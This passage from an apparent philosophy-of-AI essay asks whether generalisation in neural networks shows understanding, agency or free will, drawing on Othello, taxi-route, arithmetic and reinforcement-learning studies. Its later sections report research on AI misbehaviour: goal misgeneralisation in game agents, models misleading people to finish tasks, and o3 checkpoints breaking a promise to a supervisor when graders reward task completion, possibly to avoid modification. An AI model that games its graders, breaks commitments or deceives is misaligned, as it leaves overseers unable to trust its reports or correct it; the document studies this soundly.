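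Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of Othello moves without giving it the rules or showing it a board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that the network learned to continue games with legal moves, even when they withheld from training every game with a certain opening, about a quarter of the possible games. Linear probes did badly at reading the board from the network's activations, but more complex probes got as few as 1.7% of squares wrong. These complex probes failed on a network with random weights.

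The team then edited the activations to encode a different board. The network mostly switched to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could reach that position. Li compares the network to a crow that has listened to people calling their Othello moves and begins to call legal moves itself. Someone finds seeds under its perch, laid out like the current board. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

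Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg reported a simpler structure in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). Linear probes worked after all when they classified pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so it makes sense that it records the board from the point of view of the player about to move.

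In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found similar board features in all of them. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes OthelloGPT as first updating its internal representation of the board, then using it to predict legal moves.

That description fits some games and some networks better than others. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found hints that the original network uses other methods near the end of a game. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared two versions of the network, one trained on championship games and the other on computer-generated ones. Both did well on the usual tests. But when the researchers forced unexpected moves, the version trained on championship games failed immediately, while the other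 still produced nearly perfect games.

### A map inside a taxi network

Vafa and colleagues, who studied the Manhattan network whose answers implied nonexistent roads, argue that a high rate of legal moves can be poor evidence of an internal model. In a version of Connect Four where each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

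Three networks each learned from a different kind of taxi route: shortest paths, slightly altered shortest paths and random routes. All three nearly always suggested a turn that existed. A stricter test used pairs of routes that reached the same corner and had the same destination, so the possible ways to continue were the same for both. The network trained on random routes still treated the two routes differently at about half of the corners tested, and the other two networks did much worse.

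Detours also caused errors. Replacing 1% of the shortest-path network's turns with other legal ones reduced its share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. When three-quarters of the turns were replaced with the legal turn each network rated lowest, the random-route network still completed about half its routes, and the other two completed none.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that none of the networks had recovered the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, have since examined the activations of the random-route network and reached a different conclusion. They could read the taxi's current corner from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of corners. They also edited the activations to place the taxi at a different corner next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network chose the correct turn from the new corner. It never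 chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in 8% of trials when they inserted a random corner instead.

Beckmann and colleagues argue that the network has a good map but sometimes loses track of its position. Its codes for more than 4,500 corners overlap because they share a small part of the network's activations. Late in a long ride, with the destination still far away, the signal for the true corner weakens and the code for another corner can take over. The network may then suggest a turn that exists only at the other corner. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides with no impossible turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Performance on detours rose from 63% to 72%, so the weak signal explains some of those failures but not all.

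Vafa and colleagues considered whether their results could be explained by the network having a good map but making occasional errors. They added random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate, and the map they reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one than the map from the network's routes. But random errors are a poor comparison if the network's errors come from confusing particular corners.

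The shortest-path network found the shortest possible route on 97% of journeys between new pairs of places. Vafa and colleagues could also recover its current corner 91% of the time, so it held some information about its location. But Beckmann and colleagues could read only 13% of corners from it with at least 90% accuracy, and their test for streets succeeded 24% of the time, against 89% for the random-route network. The shortest-path network may have a map in a form their probes missed. If it doesn't, a network can plan excellent new routes with only a poor map, which is evidence against inferring a good internal model from generalisation.

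### Arithmetic by several partial methods

Large language models can add by combining the results of several processes. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Claude 3.5, an Anthropic model studied in 2025, adds 36 and 59. One process estimates that the answer is around 92. Another works out that the last digit is 5. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92. A third process finds that the last two digits are 95, and the model's answer comes from adding the effects of all three.

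Freeborn reports a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that the models they examined did addition using many heuristics, rules of thumb that each work for some numbers. The models had neither memorised sums nor learned the general rule. Together, the heuristics can produce correct answers to sums that were not in the training data, which explains how the models generalise.

Such a model may still be able to add. Working out the last digit separately is part of the school method, and Levesque argued that other methods count as adding too. But unlike the pamphlet in his Summation Room, a collection of heuristics may work only for the numbers for which training made them useful, and language models have tended to make more mistakes as numbers get larger.

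### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to distinguish three tiers of understanding. Each consists in a different way of making connections.

The first tier is conceptual understanding, in which a model connects the many ways that one thing can appear. The main example comes from a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet by Templeton and colleagues. The researchers used a tool that separates a layer's activations into simpler components, called features, and found one that responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and even to pictures of it. This feature reached its highest activation only when the bridge was present, so it wasn't just a feature for bridges or landmarks in general.

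The researchers then tested whether the feature affected the model's output. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it produced the answer "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." This shows that the feature can change the model's output in a way that matches the feature's apparent meaning. However, the setting was so far above the normal range that the result is weaker evidence of what the feature does in ordinary conversation. A better test would be to see whether switching the feature off makes the model worse at questions about the bridge without changing its other answers.

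The second tier, state-of-the-world understanding, connects such features into facts, for example that Marie Curie was a physicist. It also includes tracking changes, as the Othello network does. In the third tier, principled understanding, a model replaces many separate facts with a rule that produces them all. The paper's example is the circular method for modular addition.

The tiers describe particular mechanisms, and one model may use all the kinds together. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" and compare it to a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and rarely consult each other. For example, researchers have found a circuit that checks whether an argument is logically valid, but other processes that respond to the argument's content can outweigh it, making the model more likely to reject a valid argument if its premises are absurd. People make this mistake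 too, though Beckmann and Queloz think people are better at noticing and overriding it.

In 2025, Jack Merullo and colleagues identified the weights in a language model that matter for only a few inputs and removed them. The model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning was largely unaffected. Its reasoning therefore didn't depend mainly on the weights that stored particular passages.

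### The Fractured Understanding Hypothesis

Freeborn proposes the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis to explain why networks so often end up with a patchwork of methods. Under this hypothesis, deep learning systems can gain real understanding, but it usually consists of pieces that work locally rather than a small set of general principles.

He describes five kinds of fracture. A network may use variables that don't match the natural ones for its subject, such as when it fits Mars's position in the sky directly and has nothing that represents an orbit. It may have many separate rules where one would do. A small change in the input may move it from one rule to another and change its answer abruptly. It may rely on a shortcut, such as the scanner mark. Finally, it may mix several factors together, so it can't reuse one without the others.

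Freeborn gives three reasons to expect patchwork solutions. Large networks can represent them as easily as unified ones. Training improves a network in small steps, so it tends to reach a patchwork first. Once the patchwork gives good answers, further training does little to replace it. Modular addition was an exception because it follows a simple rule and weight decay continued to favour a compact solution.

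If he is right, we should expect what researchers call a "jagged frontier", where a system beats people at some hard tasks and fails at easy ones. Success on one question would then be only weak evidence that the system will succeed on the next, because a different piece may handle each. This would also explain why the same system can provoke two opposite reactions.

The patchwork hypothesis is hard to test because a patchwork could produce almost any mixture of successes and failures, so uneven results alone don't confirm it. Researchers would need to identify the pieces first and then predict where the system will fail. Uneven performance can also have other causes. The random-route taxi network had a single accurate map, but it failed because it lost track of its position.

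Freeborn's evidence comes mostly from small networks, and he says large language models need separate treatment. He thinks we should first ask whether they understand language, and then whether that gives them an understanding of the world. He also accepts that much human understanding is piecemeal. For example, a physicist doesn't solve Newton's equations to catch a ball, and would probably miss one thrown on the Moon.

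### Does the structure belong to the system?

The Othello experiments suggest that the network itself represents the board, although researchers' probes might have introduced some of these structures. A powerful enough probe might work out the board from the list of moves, but the same kind of probe failed on a random network, and linear probes succeeded despite being too simple to compute much themselves. The editing experiments are stronger evidence, because the network's moves changed with no probe involved in choosing them.

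Other findings are less secure. When Beckmann and Queloz plotted the directions that the Othello probes had learned, neighbouring squares on the board appeared next to each other. This layout resembles a picture of the board inside the network, but some of it may come from the method, since Li and colleagues had found a weaker version with probes trained on random transformations of the moves. Nobody has shown that the network uses the layout. The tool used to find the Golden Gate Bridge feature has a similar weakness, because it can also extract seemingly meaningful features from networks with random weights. The intervention therefore matters more than the label researchers give a feature.

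Freeborn says that a probe is the investigator's tool and that a system gets no credit for conclusions only the investigator can draw. He finds this hard to apply to one of his own examples. He trained a network to reproduce numbers that describe the surface of a ring doughnut, and the surface implied by its answers correctly had one hole. But a separate program had to extract that surface and count the hole, and Freeborn describes this program as the investigator's tool in one place and as part of the system in another. If the program is the investigator's tool, the network contains information from which someone could work out the number of holes, but the network can't work it out on its own.

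### Is an internal model enough?

Even if a model clearly belongs to the system, having it may not be enough for understanding. The student whose brain encodes Newton's law but who keeps misapplying it was one reason to doubt that it is. Real networks can fail in a similar way. In a 2026 study cited by Beckmann and colleagues, Lepori and colleagues found that language models can form a representation from the text they are given and still fail to use it when a task requires it.

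Using a model can also take several abilities. The random-route taxi network has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, which encodes the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the network still chose turns that existed but became much worse at reaching distant places. Similarly, someone who knows every street in Manhattan understands the street plan, but can't navigate without knowing which way to go. Beckmann and colleagues therefore suggest asking which of these abilities a network has and when they work together, instead of whether it "has a world model".

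On a hybrid account of understanding, there is a good case that the addition network understands addition modulo 113, because it has a compact model of the subject and uses it to answer new questions. It has learned no other arithmetic. The case is weaker for large language models, because researchers have traced only some of their mechanisms, and finding a convincing circuit for one task doesn't show how the model performs another.

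A sceptic who requires grounding, a suitable connection between symbols and the things they stand for, can accept the results of all these experiments and still doubt that the systems understand. The Othello network's internal board would fit any other game with the same structure, and people decided that its symbols stand for squares. But requiring contact with real games would favour the network trained on championship games, which has a link to boards that people played on, even though the network trained on computer-generated games coped far better with unexpected moves.

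The sceptic's case is weaker for modular addition, which isn't about any particular objects. The sum has the same answer whether the numbers stand for hours, coins or nothing, so it is unclear what further connection the network would need.

Probes and edits show how a network arrives at 13, but not whether it experiences anything, so they can't satisfy a sceptic who thinks understanding requires experience. This sceptic can accept every step of the circular method and still deny that the network understands the sum, but they can't argue that the network only repeats stored sums.

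## Does generalisation make a system an agent?

There is a good case that the network that adds numbers modulo 113 understands modular addition. If it does, and step 4 of the argument from generalisation is right, it is also an agent. But it only receives two numbers and returns a third, so it is hard to say what goal it could be pursuing.

The answer depends on what "agent" means. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, notes that AI researchers often call a system an agent without implying that it has a point of view or can bear moral responsibility, while philosophers tend to mean something more. The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines AI as the study of agents that receive information from their environment and perform actions. By that definition, AI systems are agents whether or not they generalise.

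Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), divides the more demanding accounts of agency into behavioural accounts, which are based on what a system does, and architectural accounts, which are based on how it works inside. Wong thinks behavioural accounts tend to count non-agents as agents, while architectural accounts tend to exclude anything built differently from us.

### Predicting behaviour from goals

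The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known behavioural account. He described three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the state of its parts. From the design stance, we rely on what it is for, so we expect a thermostat to switch on the heating when the room gets cold, whatever its wiring. From the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and desires. Wong's example is Krisztina, who likes Handel. If we know this, we can predict that she will buy a ticket when the opera house puts on his *Orlando*, without knowing anything about her brain. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and goals if we need the intentional stance to make sense of its behaviour.

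List uses a similar test. Some critics say AI systems can't be agents because they are only mechanisms. He answers that a person is also a biophysical mechanism at a lower level of description. But we still need to mention people's goals to explain why they vote or turn up for work.

We risk taking this stance too easily. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people see agency even in simple shapes moving on a screen. So we should attribute goals to a system only when doing so improves our predictions. Dung points out in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024) that it doesn't help to say a pocket calculator wants to get its sums right, because there is no state that it keeps seeking or maintaining. But saying that a chess program is trying to capture the queen helps us predict that it will look for another line of attack if its opponent blocks one.

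An image classifier is like the calculator in this respect. A language model trained only to predict text is a harder case. Dung thinks we can best predict what such a model will do by assuming that its goal is accurate prediction. But we seem to be able to predict it just as well from the design stance, since we already know that developers built it to predict text. A system that really pursued accurate prediction might steer a conversation towards phrases that are easy to predict, but this kind of training doesn't reward a model for doing so.

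### Learning from the results of actions

Fred Dretske's account of agency is architectural and requires learning. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) explains it with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. Pecking in that state brings food, so the state comes to cause pecking. According to Dretske, the bird now acts, because it has learned to connect the state with pecking, partly because the state indicates red pellets. A thermostat also has a state that indicates cold and switches on the heating, but it doesn't act on this account because an engineer made that connection.

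Butlin objects that Dretske's account makes AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, an agent. Training links the internal pattern that indicates pandas to the label "panda", so AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions, but it pursues no goal.

Butlin argues that AlexNet cannot do one thing for the sake of what it makes possible later. AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which every training picture comes with the right answer and the system's answer does not affect which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, a system receives only a score, and each of its outputs affects the situation it faces next, so it has to learn when to give up points now to get more later.

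One method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, *a*′ is the best action available there, and *γ* is a number that usually makes later rewards count for less. Suppose going left at a fork earns 1 point and ends the game, while going right earns nothing but leads to a room where the next move earns 10. If *γ* is 0.9, then once the system has learned that the move in the room is worth 10, its estimate for going right rises towards 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Its estimate for going left stays at 1. The system comes to go right because doing so leads to a larger reward later.

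Butlin counts a system as an agent only if learning of this kind produced its behaviour. Oddly, this means that if supervised learning trained a second network to copy an agent's every move, Butlin would say the copy isn't an agent, even though it behaves in the same way. Knowing which network is the agent wouldn't help anyone predict what either does, so the case for his view is that it explains their behaviour better. The original turns right because turning right led to points in the past, whereas the copy turns right because it was trained on examples of the original doing so.

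### Needs, reasons and degrees

Other architectural accounts tie agency to life. *Perceiving Plants*, a post on the Brains blog, notes that a water wheel may have the goal of powering a mill but, unlike a plant, doesn't aim to maintain itself. In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed that an agent regulates its interactions with its environment according to what it needs to keep going. *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) describes a similar, common view that agency comes from the special control living things have over themselves. A language model doesn't need to answer well to keep itself going, so on these accounts it isn't an agent, however widely it generalises.

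This gives a clear meaning to "goals of one's own", but people also pursue goals that don't help them survive. A hunger striker, for example, acts on a goal of her own against the needs of her body. A defender can reply that only a creature with bodily needs could develop such a goal. That may be true of every agent we have met so far, but it doesn't follow that agents can't arise in other ways.

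A more traditional view in philosophy is that agents act for reasons. Wong notes that having reasons seems to require some understanding. If so, every agent has some understanding. But Step 4 depends on the converse, that anything with understanding is an agent, which this view doesn't support.

Dung thinks that no single requirement is enough and rates systems on five scales:

- goal-directedness, which is seeking out certain states and keeping to them despite disturbances
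- autonomy, which is starting to act without a prompt and relying on what one has learned
- efficacy, which is affecting the world without someone else's help
- planning, which is choosing actions for their longer-term results
- intentionality, which is acting for reasons that one can reflect on

A system can score high on one scale and low on another, but it must have some goal-directedness to be an agent. Bacteria meet this minimum because they reliably avoid harmful substances. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) gives a similar list of seven capacities. Both accounts include learning as an aid to pursuing goals, so it can't make up for a lack of goals.

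### Generalising without acting, acting without generalising

Chai and Railton remark that people don't usually count image recognisers or AlphaFold as agents, because these systems only predict and classify. Yet AlphaFold generalises to new proteins on a scale no person could match.

Chai and Railton also describe the larva of a sponge, which has only a precursor of a nervous system and can't plan. It swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a suitable place on a reef to settle. They see little reason to deny that it is a very limited kind of agent. But its few responses suit the conditions in which its ancestors lived, and we shouldn't expect them to work well in other conditions.

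| System | Do goals help us predict it? | Did it learn from the results of its actions? | Does it maintain itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | No | No | No |
| Sponge larva | Yes, in a minimal way | Probably not | Yes |
| Game-playing system trained by reinforcement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Language model trained only to predict text | Disputed | No | No |

The image classifier isn't an agent on any of these accounts. If it understands anything, even in a thin sense, then step 4 is false. A defender of step 4 can say that real understanding requires aims, which the classifier lacks. But then step 2 is true only if whatever generalises as people do has aims, and the classifier's success with new pictures is no evidence of that.

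Cappelen and Dever treat ChatGPT's answers as actions and conclude from this that it has goals. AlexNet also answers a question when it labels a picture, but we can explain the label without attributing intentions to AlexNet. So we need a reason beyond the quality of ChatGPT's answers to think that they are actions.

### When a language model runs as an agent

Butlin concluded in 2022 that language models trained only to predict text are not agents. When such a model writes a paragraph, each word it produces becomes part of its next input. But during training its outputs had no effect on its inputs, so it couldn't learn to choose a word for how it would affect what it could write later. He said this could change if training let outputs affect later inputs and the system had a way to evaluate whole sequences.

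Reinforcement learning on complete answers seems to meet both conditions, and developers now use a great deal of it. Wong accepts that such training appears to give ChatGPT goals in some sense, but doubts that it is an agent, partly because it did badly on coloured-grid puzzles like those in ARC-AGI. Later systems have solved most of these puzzles, which removes that reason for doubt. ChatGPT's low score was also better evidence about its reasoning than about its goals.

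Developers also connect models to other software. On Dung's scales, a language model on its own lacks autonomy, because it does nothing until someone prompts it, and efficacy, because it produces only text. Chai and Railton describe a more capable system, which responds to a request for a film ticket by checking what is showing, reading reviews, considering what the user has liked before and buying a ticket. Such a system usually combines a language model with a memory, tools and components for planning.

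The model and the whole arrangement can both be agents, since, as Chai and Railton point out, an organised group can be made up of agents and also be an agent itself. Suppose the system keeps the request and its findings in a file of notes. If someone deletes the file halfway through, the model will do nothing more about the ticket, but if someone keeps the file and swaps in another company's model, the search will probably continue. So the goal of buying this ticket belongs to the whole arrangement. Other tendencies stay with the model wherever developers install it. A model that misleads people in order to finish its tasks, whether it is buying tickets or writing code, will still do so with a new file of notes.

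The user chose the goal in this example. Chai and Railton say that people still set most of the final goals of AI agents, while the systems choose the steps. That weakens the claim that these are the system's own goals. However, an employee who follows instructions is still an agent, partly because she could refuse or resign, so it is relevant whether a system has any tendencies that don't come from its instructions.

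### The same goal by new means

Pursuing the same result by new means when circumstances change is a kind of generalisation that does count towards agency. For example, someone who wants a film ticket will go to the box office if the website is down. This fits the definition in MacDermott, Fox and colleagues' *Agency from a causal perspective*, which treats agency as acting as if trying to direct the world in some particular direction. That direction needn't be the one the system's designers wanted.

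Psychologists can test whether an animal is acting towards a goal or from habit. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported experiments in which rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenters then made the rats ill after they ate that food, away from the lever. When the rats could press the lever again, they pressed it less, even though no food came out to remind them of the illness. A rat pressing only from habit would have kept pressing as often as before. Dung suggests using such tests to find out whether a system chooses actions for their outcomes.

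The first experiments on whether AI systems learn the intended goal used simple video games. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a system on CoinRun, in which a character must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward and was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the character generally ran past it to the end, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

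They called this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from the ordinary failure in which a system can no longer do anything sensible. The goals "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" fitted every training level equally well. Putting the coin in a random place in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a system using a later method learned to go for the coin in new levels without receiving any reward there.

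To decide whether a badly scoring system is still pursuing something, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of its path through the game, *τ*. On one, it pursues some goal *R*, and the probability of the path is

*p*ₐ(*τ*) = Σ *p*(*τ*|*R*) *η*(*R*)

where *η*(*R*) is the prior probability of each goal and the sum runs over all the goals considered. On the other, it follows some fixed rule without a goal, and a similar sum over possible rules gives *p*ᵣ(*τ*). If *p*ₐ is larger on average, the system counts as goal-directed. This is close to a mathematical version of the intentional stance. The researchers calculated these sums only for a simple grid world, and judged the video games by how the characters behaved.

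Another of their games gives stronger evidence of a goal than CoinRun, where a critic could say that the character was just in the habit of moving right. A mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner, in mazes it had never seen. A mouse that only moved up or right would soon get stuck in most mazes. This one had to take detours, sometimes away from the corner, so it was reaching the same place by new means. It still failed to get the cheese, so a system can show signs of a goal while performing badly by its designers' standard.

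### Pleasing the user or the grader

Researchers could separate the coin from the end of the level by moving the coin. Helping users is harder to separate from scoring well with graders, the automated processes that score a language model's outputs in reinforcement learning. As long as graders reward what users want, a model that aims to help and a model that aims for high scores behave the same way, so they would get the same marks on ordinary tests, even if the questions were new.

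Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents implied that graders prefer a certain style of computer code and that users prefer the alternative. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. None of them described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then measured

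*R*(grader prefers *f*) − *R*(user prefers *f*)

where *R* is the share of a copy's answers that have the feature *f*. A positive result means that the model tends to side with the grader. As a check, they tried the method on models that they had trained to please graders, users or the company's leaders. It mostly identified the right target, but it was less reliable for the model trained to please users.

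They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a single training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its work. Some copies had learned that graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and others had learned the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when graders reward finishing the task | Broke its promise when graders reward honesty |
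|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

This resembles the experiment with the rats, because both copies had the same task and tool and differed only in what they had learned about graders and leaders. A fixed habit of breaking or keeping promises would have produced similar figures in both columns. In tests of coding style, the tendency to side with the grader also grew during training, while conflicts that didn't involve a grader, such as users against EU law, showed little change. The trend fits Butlin's view that reinforcement learning gives rise to goals.

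The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might seek approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, and their measure doesn't distinguish this from seeking approval for its own sake. Similarly, an employee who flatters her manager may want the manager's approval or may want a promotion, and we might not be able to tell which while the manager can still promote her.

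People can also dispute whether the late version of o3 has a goal of its own. Dennett's test favours saying it does, since we predict its behaviour better if we know what it has learned about graders. Someone who thinks having goals requires a self-maintaining body will disagree, and more results of this kind wouldn't change their mind. That training produced the tendency doesn't settle whether the goal is o3's own, because evolution and upbringing produced many of our own tendencies.

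### Does handling the unforeseen require agency?

Some people argue that only an agent can generalise really well. If they are right, generalising that well would be evidence of agency, whether or not it showed understanding.

The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell (2023), in *Why free will is required for true artificial intelligence*, argues that systems which only receive data will never have general intelligence, because they can't intervene to find out what causes what. Night always follows day, for example, but day doesn't cause night. To find out whether one thing causes another, we have to prevent the first and see whether the second still happens. Chai and Railton add that every action is also an experiment, since its result may not be what the agent expected. They mention AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers found that it played better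 as they removed human input.

AlphaZero shows that acting can help a system learn, but not that acting is necessary. AlphaFold generalises without acting on anything, though people who think it is necessary might reply that proteins are a narrow subject and that no new protein is truly unforeseen. The Manhattan taxi networks are a better test, because none of them chose the routes it learned from. The network trained on random routes formed a better map than the one trained on shortest routes. Random routes include the wrong turns that an explorer would make. The network benefited from data on the results of many different moves, even though it hadn't made those moves itself. Similarly, a language model's training text contains reports of many experiments that people have carried out.

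A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. If nobody has recorded what a button does, someone has to press it to find out. The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so players have to learn them this way. GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than a typical person, which it is very unlikely to have managed by pressing buttons at random. That is good evidence that it chose actions for their later results. But the evidence comes from how it explored the games, and a system can give correct answers about millions of new proteins without exploring anything.

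## Does generalisation give a system free will?

The last step of the argument from generalisation goes from agency to free will. Agency alone can't be enough, because then a sponge larva swimming towards a reef would have free will. A defender of the argument can reply that the larva lacks flexibility, and that an agent which copes with new situations as people do has whatever the larva is missing. Whether this reply is right depends on what free will requires.

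Philosophers disagree about free will mainly because of determinism, the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later. Compatibilists think people could have free will even if determinism is true, usually because they take freedom to mean acting on one's own reasons without coercion or compulsion. Incompatibilists think determinism would rule out free will. Some, known as libertarians, are sure that people are free and conclude that determinism is false, while others conclude that nobody is free. List cites a survey of professional philosophers in which almost 60% called themselves compatibilists. He approaches free will by asking how we can best explain what someone does.

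### List's conditions

List's three conditions for free will are intentional agency (pursuing goals based on beliefs and desires), alternative possibilities and causal control. He defends them by pointing out that judges distinguish someone who planned a crime from someone who did harm while sleepwalking. But judges don't ask whether the criminal could have broken the laws of nature or chose her own upbringing, since nobody could pass those tests. List applies the same conditions to machines.

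List tests whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether we have good reasons to explain its behaviour as the choices of an agent. In his 2024 draft, he set a stricter test, requiring such explanations to be "explanatorily indispensable". In the final version, he treats a good explanation of this kind as evidence of free will rather than what free will consists in, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

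A simple chess computer fails List's test. We can describe it as considering every legal move and choosing the best, or as applying a fixed rule that turns each position into the next. List thinks the second description explains the computer equally well without mentioning choice, although he notes that stating the rule may require mentioning the computer's objective. A program that learned chess by playing against itself plays well in positions it never encountered in training, but it also seems to fit both descriptions. If it does, a system can generalise widely and still lack free will on List's account.

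### Could the system have done otherwise?

If a computer's exact state fixes what it does next, the computer seems to have no alternatives. Some compatibilists reply that free will doesn't require alternatives. When the Church told Martin Luther to renounce his criticisms, he reportedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other", yet he seems to have acted freely. List, however, thinks Luther could have renounced his criticisms but wasn't prepared to abandon his values.

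List keeps the requirement by distinguishing levels of description. Suppose a delivery robot has two parcels, A and B, and wants to deliver both by noon. Many states of its circuits fit that description. Under fixed rules, some of them lead the robot to deliver A first, and others lead it to deliver B first. The exact state of the circuits therefore allows only one outcome, while the robot's beliefs and goals alone allow both. List argues that the level of beliefs and goals is the one that matters for free will because it is where we explain choices.

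An incompatibilist can answer that a tossed coin has alternatives of the same kind. If we know only that someone tossed it, it could land either way, although its exact speed and height settle the result. List can say that the coin isn't an agent, but the incompatibilist is objecting to the alternatives. These appear only when we leave out the details that settle the outcome, and it is unclear why an agent's alternatives should be more real than a coin's. List replies that our best explanations of agents include these alternatives, and that we have no better guide to what is real than our best explanations.

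In *Artificial Free Will*, Delarivière gives a compatibilist account of "could have done otherwise" that is easier to test. He borrows Dennett's example of a chess program that loses a game because it failed to castle, a move that protects the king. We would learn nothing from replaying exactly the same situation, since the program would do the same again. But if the program often castles when we change the situation slightly, then in a useful sense it could have castled.

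Suppose a storm closes the airports and an AI travel agent books a customer on a night train and a ferry, a route that nobody had listed for it. The booking is evidence that the system can find options for itself, and generalisation contributes no more than this to List's second condition. It doesn't show that the system could have booked something else. To test that in Delarivière's sense, we would repeat the request with small changes, such as a more expensive ferry, and see whether the booking changed. An incompatibilist would still say that the system couldn't have done anything else in exactly the original situation.

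### What makes the difference?

List explains causal control with the example of raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. His intention makes the difference if he wouldn't have raised his arm without it, and would also have raised his arm with it in other, similar circumstances. The exact state of his brain doesn't make the difference in this sense, because he would still have voted "yes" if a few brain cells had fired differently.

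Correct answers to new questions don't test either of these claims. To test them, an experimenter has to change what a system believes or wants and see whether its behaviour changes too. The experiment in which copies of o3 learned different things about their graders came close to this, because late in training what a copy had learned strongly affected whether it broke its promise. That result is better evidence of control in List's sense than a high score on new problems.

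Generalisation doesn't show where the model's aims came from. The mouse that ran to the corner of the maze instead of to the cheese found its way through new mazes skilfully, but it would have needed much the same skill to pursue the cheese.

### Martela's two agents

Martela's *Artificial intelligence and free will* (*AI and Ethics*, 2025) applies List's conditions to two agents built on language models. One is Voyager, a real system that plays the video game Minecraft. It proposes tasks for itself, writes short programs to carry them out, and revises the programs when they fail. The other is Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone.

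Martela argues that the "only viable" way to explain what either agent does is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He concludes that both have functional free will, meaning that we can't understand or predict their behaviour without attributing free will to them. He doesn't claim that they are conscious or have what he calls physical free will, in which intentions would alter physical chains of cause and effect. But List objects that this distinction may make functional free will sound second-rate. In his view, free will was never a physical notion, so there is only one kind.

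The case that Voyager has free will is fairly strong by List's standards. If someone changed its task from mining iron to catching fish, it would presumably write a different program, so its goals seem to make a difference to its actions. It also copes with situations its developers didn't plan for. However, the developers gave it the overall aim of discovering as many different things as possible, and it works out tasks that serve this aim. If a free agent must be the source of its aims, Voyager may not be free even if its behaviour is easiest to explain by referring to them.

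Spitenik adds less support because it is fictional. It can show what we would say about a drone that behaved in a certain way, but a real drone's behaviour might have a simpler explanation.

### Why random words aren't free choices

A language model often gives different answers to the same question, which can look like the freedom to do otherwise. The variation comes from a random draw. The model gives each possible next word a score *s*, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

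*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of word *i*, and the sum is over all possible words. *T* is the temperature, which the user or developer sets. Suppose a model is recommending a way to get to work, and "train", "bus" and "taxi" have scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | Train | Bus | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 10 | 37% | 33% | 30% |

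At a temperature close to zero, the model almost always recommends the train. At a temperature of 10, its recommendation is hard to predict, but only because the scores have little influence on it. If unpredictability were freedom, raising the temperature until the model wrote nonsense would make it freer. The random numbers usually come from a program that repeats the same series whenever it starts from the same number, so someone who knew the starting number could often predict the answer.

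A person can be predictable and still have free will. List always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, and his friends can predict this because they know what he likes, but he still has a choice. *Free will as structured unpredictability* defines free will as choice "beyond deterministic prediction", but adds that the choice must be meaningful and not merely random. Meaningfulness seems to matter more than unpredictability here, since a meaningful choice can be as predictable as List's drink.

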